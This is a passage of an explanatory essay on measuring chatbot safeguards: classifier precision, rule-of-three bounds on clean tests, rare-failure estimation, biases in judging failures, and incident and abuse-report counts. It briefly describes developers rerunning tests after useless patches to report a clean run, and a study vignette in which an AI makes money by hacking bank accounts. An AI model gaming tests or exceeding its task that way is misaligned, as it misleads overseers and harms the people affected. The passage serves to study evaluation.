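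A month later, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) was more hopeful. Of the 167 models it found, researchers had tested only 14 on new groups of patients, and five of those performed well. However, all the studies that developed models, and all but two of the tests on new patients, were at high risk of bias.

The reviews disagree partly because they measure a model's performance differently. Seyedsalehi and colleagues relied heavily on the C index, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later comes to harm than to one who doesn't. The median C index on new patients was 0.81, and guessing would give 0.5. A model can rank people well and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Belsher and colleagues had found the same combination of good overall accuracy and very low precision.

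Ranking people by risk can still be worthwhile. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the 5% of visits to mental health specialists with the highest scores accounted for 48% of later suicide deaths. Only 0.26% of these patients, or about one in 385, died by suicide within 90 days. A hospital could reasonably phone everyone in that 5%, since this would reach almost half of those who will die by suicide, but it would be wrong to lock up 385 patients to prevent one death.

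The precision a model needs depends on what happens after it flags someone. According to *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, economists have calculated the precision at which such a model would be worth its cost in American primary care. If a flag leads to safety planning and phone calls, 0.07% is enough when the aim is to prevent deaths. Cognitive behavioral therapy costs more and needs 0.2%. The 0.26% among the specialists' patients is above both figures, although the settings differ. These thresholds assume that the phone calls and therapy work. Even when the response is cheap, staff may see so many false alarms that they stop taking flags seriously.

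A chatbot can take an even smaller step, such as changing its tone or showing a helpline number. When a mistake could do more damage, as with a police referral, the company can check each flag again before acting. Suppose a second program reads the whole conversation of everyone the attack classifier flagged, and keeps 90% of the dangerous users and 1% of the harmless ones. Trained staff then read the remaining conversations and keep 90% of the dangerous users still flagged and 2% of the harmless ones.

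| After this stage | Dangerous users still flagged | Harmless users still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 720 | 800,000 | 0.09% |
| Second program | 648 | 8,000 | 7.5% |
| Trained staff | 583 | 160 | 78% |

The false alarms fall from 800,000 to 160, so a system can be useful even if its precision is 0.09% at the start. At ten minutes a case, reading all the original flags would keep about 70 people busy full time. After the second program filters them, one person could read the remaining 8,648 in less than a year.

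The later stages also increase the number of missed attackers. The classifier missed 80 of the 800, and the later stages discard another 137 that it had caught. If one of those 137 went on to kill someone, the public would learn that the company had flagged the killer and then dropped the matter, which would look far worse than never having noticed. Thousands of harmless users also lose privacy, because a stranger reads their private conversations.

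The table also assumes that the stages make mistakes independently. A novelist's realistic murder plot might fool the classifier, the second program and the staff for the same reason. If the staff kept 20% of the harmless users instead of 2%, 1,600 would remain and precision would drop to 27%. Better evidence, such as a purchase or a named victim, would help more to distinguish the novelist from an attacker than a fourth reading of the same text.

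Precision is hard to measure in real use, even with good records. If the police stop someone who would have attacked, no attack follows, and anyone who checks flags against attacks will count that flag as a false alarm. Measured precision therefore falls as the police prevent more of the attacks that the classifier flags.

### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a company tests a safeguard on 1,000 conversations and finds no failures. A safeguard that fails on average once in 1,000 conversations would pass that test more than a third of the time.

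The usual way to interpret a clean record is the rule of three. If each conversation fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* conversations all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We then look for the highest *p* at which a clean record would still occur at least 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%.

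Surgeons need this rule because they sometimes claim that an operation has no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication absent from one series of patients can still occur in the next, and recommended the rule for series of more than 30 patients.

For a chatbot, the rule sets a very high bar. A failure rate of 0.3% in 1.2 million at-risk conversations a week would mean 3,600 failures, and 1,000 clean tests can't exclude that. Larger tests narrow the possibilities slowly:

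| Clean conversations | Upper 95% bound | Failures per week that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3,600 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 120 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 12 |
| 3.6 million | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 |

The conversations must also be a random sample of the relevant ones. A company sampling users at random would need about 20 million of them to find 30,000 with explicit signs of suicidal intent. The bound of about 3/*n* applies only if there are no failures, and a single failure raises it to 4.7/*n*.

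Testers often use far fewer attempts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reproduced a common kind of safety test, which gives each prompt to a model three times. For several models, a large majority of prompts produced no failures. But when a prompt passes all three attempts, the exact version of the formula gives an upper bound of 63% on its failure rate, so it could still fail more than half the time. These tests also used a setting that makes a model's answers vary as little as possible, and three nearly identical answers provide little more evidence than one.

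A company can also fool itself by testing repeatedly. A model that fails once in 1,000 conversations has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure. If the developers respond to each failure with a patch that does nothing and then restart the test, they have a 64% chance of at least one clean run within 20 tries. Reporting only that run would make the model look safer than it is.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of how developers can check their results as often as they like and still know when to stop testing. Its method puts an upper bound on the chance that the next conversation fails in a way testers have not seen before, rather than on the overall failure rate. The method builds on an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If 12 kinds of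 failure have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 conversations, the chance that the next conversation fails in a new way is about 12 in 10,000. The bound stays valid whenever the developers decide to stop. The paper tests the method on records of AI coding agents, where it's easier to agree on what counts as a new failure than in a conversation about suicide.

Some statisticians object to the rule of three because it ignores everything known before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", since a deliberately cautious bound can lead to bad decisions. If an old safeguard failed 5 times in 100,000 tests and a new one has not failed in 1,000, the new one looks nearly 30 times worse when judged by its upper bound, although the only real difference so far is that it has had fewer tests.

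Drug regulation has a similar oddity. When a side effect never appeared in a drug's trials but turns up after the drug goes on sale, regulators tell companies to estimate its frequency with the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can overstate how common the side effect is. One that affects one patient in a million could be listed as affecting one in 1,000 because the trials had 3,000 patients.

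The objection is right about decisions, where a company should use its best estimate and everything it knows. It is weaker when a company has to convince outsiders, because prior knowledge about a chatbot comes mostly from earlier versions, which may have behaved differently, and from the company that wants to release it. Anyone can check the rule of three, which is an advantage when making a public claim of safety.

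Millions of clean tests are rarely practical. One shortcut is to make failures more common on purpose and then correct for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to do this with a second model that is more likely to produce harmful answers. If a particular harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the second model as from the original, each appearance counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This can work with far fewer samples, but only if the second model produces the same kinds of failure as the original.

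Under the rule of three, bounding a risk at one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure. Methods that need fewer tests can also give a misleading estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers failures with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest of these, a method that searches for prompts likely to cause a failure often finds none and estimates the risk as zero.

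In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses instead. They estimate the probability that each prompt would cause a failure, which may be tiny but is seldom exactly zero, rather than just recording whether it did. They take the ten riskiest prompts in a small test, fit a line to how quickly risk grows among them, and extend it to predict how risky the riskiest prompt in a much larger set would be.

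In tests of misuse, the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is impressive for a test one-hundredth the size, but the two imaginary safeguards above also differ by a factor of ten. In the main test of the method, which was to predict the riskiest prompt, its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and those are the dangerous errors. Each forecast also rests on ten prompts, so it can change with the choice of test set.

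Persistent users make the risk even harder to judge, because they can build on what has already worked. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a dangerous task with four steps, in which an AI agent has failed all ten tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

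Even that guarantee requires the agent to be no more likely to succeed in real use than it was in the tests, which the tests can't establish. The rule of three has the same limitation. GPT-4o's perfect score, which the Raines' complaint cites, came from tests with single questions. A million more of them would have tightened the bound for single questions without revealing the problem in longer conversations.

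## Experiments on how people judge failures

By the arithmetic above, one public failure in a year should barely change anyone's estimate of how often a safeguard fails. Psychologists have spent half a century testing whether people reason this way. Most of their experiments don't involve AI, but they test judgments people also make after a chatbot fails someone, such as how common the failure is and whether the people responsible should have prevented it.

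### How common a failure seems

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people listened to a list of names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners tried to write down the names and remembered, on average, 12 of the famous ones and 8 of the others.

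In a better-known experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to it being easier to think of words that begin with K than words with K in third place.

The letter result has held up, but its explanation is less secure. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful repeat from 2016 with about 2,900 people. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) had objected that textbooks took both the result and the explanation for granted when almost nobody had published a replication. The 2016 study answers that objection for the result but not for the explanation, because reproducing a mistake doesn't show why people make it.

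If availability works the same way with news, heavy coverage of suicides linked to chatbots should make people overestimate how common they are. The usual evidence is a 1978 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans how many people die each year from each of 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and that newspapers overreport the same causes.

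Pachur (2024) reanalyzed these data along with two later studies from Germany and Switzerland in *The perception of dramatic risks*. In all three countries, the media covered dramatic deaths more than their frequency warranted, but only the Americans overestimated them. The combined data provided moderate evidence that drama doesn't affect people's estimates. The estimates tracked the deaths people knew of in their own social circles, and hardly tracked media coverage.

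The three samples were small (74, 45 and 85 people), and Pachur notes that news coverage may still affect how worried people are. It's also unclear whether the result extends to chatbots. Few people know anyone whom a chatbot's safeguard has failed, so they may have to rely on the news alone.

### Judging a decision after the fact

Jurors in a negligence case have to judge a precaution after the accident it might have prevented. To test how well people do this, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay $100,000 a year for a winter operator, who would prevent a type of flood that would cause $1 million in damage. Hiring the operator was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of such a flood was above 10%.

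Twenty-five students heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood, and six of them (24%) wanted to hire the operator. The other 51 heard practically the same evidence at a trial, after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery. Twenty-nine of them (57%) held the city liable, although the judge had told them to consider only what the city knew when it decided.

Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. The Duluth experiment was small, the students didn't deliberate as a jury would, and a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame. But Kamin and Rachlinski cite many other demonstrations of the bias, including some with surgeons and other physicians, so expertise doesn't seem to protect people from it.

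Outcome bias is the tendency to think less of a decision because it turned out badly, and it may affect even people who agree about the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

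Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven had shown the bias too.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than they did. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey asked another 40 people to judge a series of simple bets and told them that a fair roulette wheel decided the results. In one bet, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

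Outcome bias is the most robust finding discussed here. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation experiment with 692 people, each of whom learned of only one outcome. Ratings for success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect for psychology and larger than in the original experiment. The difference persisted among people who said that outcomes should not count.

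A company that chose a sensible threshold for its safeguard can therefore expect to look careless after a death. The same bias may lead people to credit a company with good judgment when it chose its threshold recklessly, as long as its failures stay out of the news.

### Acts, omissions and victims

Some safeguards can cause harm themselves, such as when police arrive at the home of someone who was never in danger. Experiments on vaccination suggest how people may judge this kind of harm. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children.

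A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. Most people demanded a much safer one. Those who were reluctant would tolerate about 5 deaths in 10,000 on average, and some would tolerate none. Psychologists call this omission bias, because people seem to prefer a larger harm from doing nothing to a smaller harm from doing something.

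In *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, Ritov and Baron (1995) varied what people knew about the results of a decision. In their vaccination scenario, people tolerated less risk from the vaccine when the decision maker would later learn the outcome.

A similar reluctance could keep an AI company from adopting a useful safeguard. Suppose a rule for calling the police would save ten lives a year but cause five deaths. Everyone would know about the deaths but no one would know about the survivors, so executives who expect to be judged by what becomes known would have a reason to reject the rule.

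Omission bias is more disputed than outcome bias. Connolly and Reb's *Omission bias in vaccination decisions: Where's the "omission"? Where's the "bias"?* challenges the idea that reluctance to vaccinate reflects a general preference for inaction. It's also hard to predict how the bias would affect judgments of chatbots. People with a strong omission bias might forgive a safeguard that overlooks a desperate message, because it took no action, but condemn a chatbot that replies with harmful advice, even if the same classifier error caused both failures.

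The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more broadly in 2002 that when people feel strongly about a possible outcome, they think about how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He called this probability neglect. Someone who judged safeguards this way would see little value in reducing dangerous answers from 120 a week to 12, because a tragedy would still be possible. The idea is plausible, but it's a general thesis about emotion and law, and it deserves less confidence than an effect that other researchers have replicated in a large sample.

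The identifiable victim effect, which has fared worst in replications, is the tendency to give more to one identified person in need than to a larger number who appear only as a statistic. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic studied it in field experiments on charitable donations in *Sympathy and callousness* (2007). FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* lists one attempt to replicate their work, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which found an effect size of zero to three decimal places. In another replication, based on a different experiment, 2,003 Americans were no more willing to help a single identified victim than a single unidentified one.

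These replications were about giving to charity, so a named child may still affect how people respond to a lawsuit such as the Raines'. But dismissing the reaction to such a case as an example of the identifiable victim effect requires better evidence than the donation experiments.

### When a machine makes the mistake

People seem to draw broader conclusions from a machine's error than from a person's. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about mistakes in government services such as unemployment and disability benefits. Some participants learned that an algorithm had made a mistake, and others that a human official had. The first group was more likely to expect the same failure from a different algorithm than the second group was to expect it from a different official.

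Longoni and colleagues argue that people generalize this way because they see algorithms as an outside group whose members are all alike. In a preliminary survey, 300 people rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how far various agents belonged to the same group as themselves. Human officials averaged 5.34 and algorithms 1.86. The researchers consider the generalization poorly founded, because government agencies buy their systems from different suppliers or build their own, so the systems probably have little in common.

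With chatbots, some of this generalization is justified. Millions of people use the same version of ChatGPT, so a weakness that one user encounters is probably there for the others too. A tired employee's mistake is much weaker evidence about a colleague. Generalizing from ChatGPT to a competitor's chatbot is riskier, because the competitor's may have different training and safeguards.

Longoni and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people who saw an adviser make a mistake then relied on that adviser less. The drop was bigger when the adviser was an algorithm, unless the algorithm could learn.

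Losing trust in a machine is different from blaming it, and most of the earlier evidence suggests that people blame machines less than humans when they fail. Journal of Marketing's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), a press release about research by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, reported that people are more forgiving when an algorithm used in marketing fails than when a human does. Longoni and colleagues cite similar results for self-driving cars that hit pedestrians and for discrimination by algorithms.

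Many experiments on blame ask about imaginary cases, where a harsh answer costs participants no money. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could spend points worth real money to punish people who had behaved selfishly. Some of those people had followed advice from an AI and others had followed advice from a human. Participants considered those who had followed a human less responsible, but punished both groups equally. Stated views about responsibility are therefore an unreliable guide to the penalties people would impose.

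In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. They blamed the AI more than the user, and rated it as more of a cause of the losses and better able to foresee them. This is compatible with the research in which people forgave algorithms, because those studies compared a machine with a person who made the same mistake, not with the person using it.

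None of these experiments was about a chatbot that failed a suicidal user, and the differences could matter. The user in the bank story wanted something harmless, whereas a self-harm safeguard exists for users whose own intentions put them in danger. The story also had no company in it, but in a real case people usually blame the company, which chose the threshold.

### Whether the public is wrong

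Baron and Hershey told participants everything the decision maker knew, because otherwise a bad outcome is legitimate evidence of a bad decision. They wrote that judging by results is especially reasonable when decision makers have a motive to deceive the people evaluating them. They would therefore not have concluded from their results that the public is overreacting when it criticizes a company, although the company might cite these biases as proof.

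An AI company knows what its tests found, which warnings its staff raised and roughly how many users its safeguard misses, and it has billions of dollars at stake. Outsiders who see only a death and a press release lack this information, so some distrust is sensible. They are not repeating the mistake of the students, who marked down a physician even though they knew the odds.

Baron and Hershey also use a deck of cards to explain when an outcome should change our beliefs about the future. We learn nothing about the share of red cards in an ordinary deck by drawing a card and putting it back, because we already know the share. If we don't know what is in the deck, we learn something from every draw. Chatbots that people in crisis confide in for months are like an unknown deck, so people who had never considered that one might fail in a particular way are right to change their minds when it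 does.

Hindsight may be more accurate than foresight. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that people might underestimate dangers they haven't experienced. The Duluth experiment can't rule this out, because nobody knows the true probability of the imaginary flood. The river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and a flood also required something to get stuck under the bridge. This supports the students who thought the operator wasn't worth the money. But the bridge was new, and ice or debris might have dammed the river in other years too.

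If people neglect dangers until someone is hurt, a vivid case can bring their concern closer to the right level. Experiments on judgment can't show whether it makes them too concerned, because that depends on the actual rate of harm.

It is also reasonable to give great weight to a death. The students in Duluth were applying a common legal test, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the damage multiplied by its probability. If the flood had threatened $10 million instead of $1 million, the operator would have been worth hiring at a yearly probability of only 1%. A more severe outcome justifies acting at a lower probability, but it would be an error to ignore the probability altogether.

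It is fairest to call people biased when the facts are already public. Suppose a company publishes how many misses and false alarms it expects at each threshold, independent experts agree on the best one, and then a user the safeguard missed dies. The death might show that the estimates were wrong. If it doesn't, and misses are as frequent as predicted, people who condemn the threshold because of this death are making the same mistake as the students who rated the heart operation.

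### What reduces the biases

Presenting a problem in terms of proportions can help. Tversky and Kahneman showed 73 people a grid of six rows, each with five X's and one O. A path takes one symbol from each row, and they asked whether more paths contain six X's or five X's and an O. The second kind is more common, at about 40% of paths against 33%, but only 13 people recognized this. Of 50 other people who could win a dollar for solving the same problem, 38 got it wrong.

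Another 82 people heard about six card players who each draw from a deck in which five-sixths of the cards are marked X. The problem is mathematically the same, and 71 of them got it right. Tversky and Kahneman thought the grid drew attention to individual examples, while the card game drew attention to the overall proportion. They believed the people given the card game were also using a mental shortcut, which happened to give the right answer here.

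This is some reason to publish a safeguard's failure rate next to any account of a single failure. But knowing the rate doesn't eliminate outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues' participants had to answer a question about what percentage of patients die from the heart operation before they could rate it. They all knew it was 8%, but the patient's death still lowered their opinion of the decision.

Teaching people about their biases may not help either. Small and colleagues found that when they taught people that donors give more to identified victims than to statistical ones, people gave less to the identified victims and no more to the others. Given the failed replication, this at most suggests that a campaign to make people care less about one child's death might not make them care more about the deaths they never hear about.

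Hindsight bias is also hard to reduce. According to Kamin and Rachlinski's review, it doesn't help to warn people about the bias, urge them to try harder or reward them for unbiased answers. In some experiments, making people state reasons why events might have turned out differently has reduced it. In one version of the Duluth trial, the judge only asked the students to think of such alternatives. This had no detectable effect, with 56% of them holding the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard the ordinary trial. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that a verdict form could require jurors to write the alternatives down.

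The most thorough remedy is to hide the outcome from the people who judge the decision. That is difficult in court, because jurors can infer from the trial itself that something went wrong. It would be much easier inside an AI company. After a death, the company could take the conversation up to the point where the safeguard had to act and mix it with similar conversations in which nobody came to harm. Reviewers who didn't know which conversation preceded the death could then judge what the safeguard should have done in each.

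The public can't forget that someone has died, but it could judge the company's decision against a record from before the death. If the company had published its threshold, its reasons and the number of misses it expected, critics could check whether the decision made sense at the time, and the company could not invent a better justification afterwards.

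## Incident counts and harm rates

A company that publishes how many misses it expects must also count the misses that occur. Outsiders can rarely make that count themselves, so they rely on lists of incidents that reached the news. When such a list grows, it's tempting to conclude that chatbots are becoming more dangerous. But it could also grow because more people use them, or because reporters and lawyers find a larger share of the harm:

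recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harm recorded

Suppose that in one year use triples, harm per use halves, and the share of harm recorded quadruples. The list of incidents becomes six times as long, although total harm has risen by only half.

### How an incident gets into a database

Two public databases collect AI incidents of every kind, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each works. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group them into incidents. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news stories. At the time of the paper, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 14,530 incidents and hazards (events that could lead to harm).

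Harm enters either database only if someone notices it, connects it to AI, records it and tells someone else, and the database then picks up the report. The databases will probably include a shocking chatbot answer that spreads on American social media but miss a credit-scoring model that quietly penalizes certain neighborhoods in a country where few people speak English.

The AI Incident Database received 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions from 123 named contributors, so its count could rise just because a few of them had more free time.

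The OECD's software, by contrast, counts too many incidents. It processes news in four-day windows and may treat articles published further apart as separate events. It could count one death as three incidents if the death makes the news when the family sues, when the company responds and when a judge rules.

The software also records general trends as incidents. OECD's *AI Misuse Drives Surge in Child Sexual Abuse Content Online* (2026) is an entry for a year of statistics from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline. The entry's AI-written summary gives a 260-fold increase in AI-generated abuse material, but according to Fortune (2026), that increase was in videos alone, from 13 to 3,443.

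### Chatbots and self-harm in the United States

To get from counts to rates, Mengesha and colleagues first ask how many harmful events happen in a given period among a certain group with a certain opportunity for harm. In their main example, the group is conversations between Americans and chatbots, and the opportunity arises when the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A harmful event occurs when the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. They compare 2024 with 2025.

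| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 10 times |
| Individual cases among them, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
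| Harmful responses per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 | 0.6 times |

Much of the apparent increase in raw counts comes from entries that don't describe a specific case of harm. Of the 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, three are about safety tests and three are general stories, including one on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. A language model estimated that the 2025 entries contained between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful events in total, and two of the general stories accounted for almost all of them.

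Individual cases tripled in both databases, and the estimated number of conversations also tripled. This doesn't show that the risk per conversation stayed the same, because there are so few cases. If each of eight cases were equally likely to fall in either of two years, a split at least as uneven as six to two would happen 29% of the time.

Because the databases contain so few cases, Mengesha and colleagues estimate the number of conversations from usage figures. They estimate that about 34 million Americans used chatbots each week in January 2024 and about 243 million in December 2025. They apply OpenAI's 0.15% estimate to these users, the same estimate that gave the 1.2 million at-risk conversations a week used earlier.

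OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and the researchers use it for both years and every chatbot, so the threefold increase in conversations comes entirely from growth in users. If people also became more willing to confide in chatbots, the true increase was larger.

The estimate of harmful responses has a more serious weakness. The researchers assume that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These rates come from OpenAI's tests of successive models, for which the company deliberately chose conversations likely to produce bad answers. OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use. The real rates were almost certainly lower, perhaps much lower, so neither 2.4 million nor 4 million is a reliable count of the people whom chatbots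 failed.

The trend may still be about right. If the real failure rates were always a hundredth of the test rates, there would be 24,000 harmful responses in 2024 and 40,000 in 2025, and the rate would fall just as much. Mengesha and colleagues make the general argument that a constant bias cancels out in a comparison of two periods.

The assumed failure rate falls by 60% between September and October 2025, and OpenAI estimated that failures in ordinary use fell by 65% after its update. This is slight evidence that the ratio between the two rates stayed roughly constant over that step, but it comes from one update by one company. The same rates may be badly wrong for companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users.

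Mengesha and colleagues classify the overall result as "mitigating", their term for more exposure but less harm per exposure, and give this classification a weight of 58.6%. They give 9.8% to "escalating", in which harm per exposure rises too, and the remaining 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

These weights depend on margins of error that the researchers chose, which were a factor of two either way for harmful responses and 1.5 for conversations. The method also moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is uncertain. Without that adjustment, the same inputs give about an 82% chance that harm per conversation fell by more than 5%, and about an 85% chance that total harm rose. Neither figure includes the chance that the test results are a poor guide to the trend.

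Comparing whole years can also hide a reversal within one of them, as the researchers acknowledge. Their inputs imply that this happened in 2025. With 243 million weekly users and a failure rate of 8%, there would have been about 130,000 harmful responses in December, compared with a monthly average of 200,000 in 2024. Total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but the monthly count peaked at roughly 600,000 in July and had fallen below the 2024 average by the end of the year.

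According to Mengesha and colleagues, a "mitigating" result suggests that existing safeguards are working. That reasoning is circular in this example. The rate of harm falls because OpenAI's newer models did better on OpenAI's tests, so the result adds no independent evidence that the safeguards work outside those tests.

### When a higher count may be good news

American law requires technology companies to report any child sexual abuse material they become aware of on their services to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse, runs it and passes reports to the police. OpenAI's reports have risen enormously:

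| First half of | Reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

Park (2024), a policy executive at OpenAI, gave the 2024 figures in a letter to two senators, and OpenAI published the latest ones on its *Trust & transparency* page. Between the first two periods, the number of reports rose 79-fold but the number of pieces of content rose only 23-fold. The average report covered more than three pieces in 2024 and about one in 2025, so part of the rise in reports came from a change in how OpenAI grouped its findings.

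WIRED's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025) says that OpenAI attributed the increase to greater capacity to review cases, more products that accepted image uploads, and more users. ChatGPT's weekly users had roughly quadrupled in a year, so reports per user still rose about 20-fold. A real increase in attempted abuse may have contributed to that rise, but the report count isn't enough to isolate it.

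The count also does not measure the number of individual offenders or images. OpenAI says it may report the same user or image more than once, and it files supplementary reports on the worst cases. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), it says it reports requests for abuse material as well as uploads, so a request that is refused still adds to the total.

Most lawsuits allege that a safeguard missed something, whereas most of these reports are about danger that a safeguard caught. So the number would rise if OpenAI improved its detection, and would fall to almost zero if OpenAI switched detection off, even though children would then be less safe.

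Better software can also reduce a count. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new classifier for abuse images. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Anyone who tracked only the number of flags might think that abuse had nearly halved.

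The most misleading count so far came from Amazon. According to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the number of reports that companies or the public linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The New York Times published the figures for the first half of 2025 under a headline saying that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. A press release for a Senate bill then cited the article.

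In January 2026 Bloomberg revealed that most of the reports came from Amazon's scans of its AI training data. Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that people misread the reports because companies tick the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form for different reasons. Amazon ticked it 380,000 times in six months because it had found matches to known abuse images in its training data, and it said none of the material was AI-generated. At least 78% of the 485,000 "AI-related" reports in that period therefore did not involve AI-generated images.

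Many of Amazon's reports may not have involved abuse at all. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Amazon deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced a high percentage of false positives, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon was trying not to miss anything, which is reasonable when a human reviewer removes the false alarms. But the reports it sent to NCMEC lacked the details investigators needed, and investigators were left to deal with the false positives.

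For all of 2025, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports to Amazon. Among the others, more than 182,000 involved people who possessed AI-generated abuse material, made it or tried to make it. That is a serious problem, but it is about an eighth of the total. NCMEC could not determine AI's role in over 200,000 more, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

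A change in the law, like a change in software, can change the number of reports. In 2024 Congress extended companies' reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Trafficking reports rose by 323% in 2025, and NCMEC says the new duty is giving it a more realistic picture of the crime.

### Prevalence on social platforms

Social media companies can measure their misses more directly, because they can look at what their users see. Facebook's main measure is prevalence, which it defines as the share of content views that go to content that breaks its rules. The company estimates this by sampling the content people saw and labeling what broke the rules.

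Facebook measures harmful content by views because a post does more harm when more people see it. Its *Hard Questions* (2018) gives the example of hate speech that gets a million views in ten minutes, which is far worse than hate speech that gets ten views in half an hour.

Prevalence is a better measure than the number of posts a company removes, which could rise because moderators improved or because users behaved worse. It's also better than the proactive rate, the share of removed posts that the company found before any user complained. Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech was over 97% in 2021, but as Facebook (2021) conceded, the rate doesn't measure what it missed. A company could find 97% of the posts it removes before any user complains and still overlook most of the hate speech on its site.

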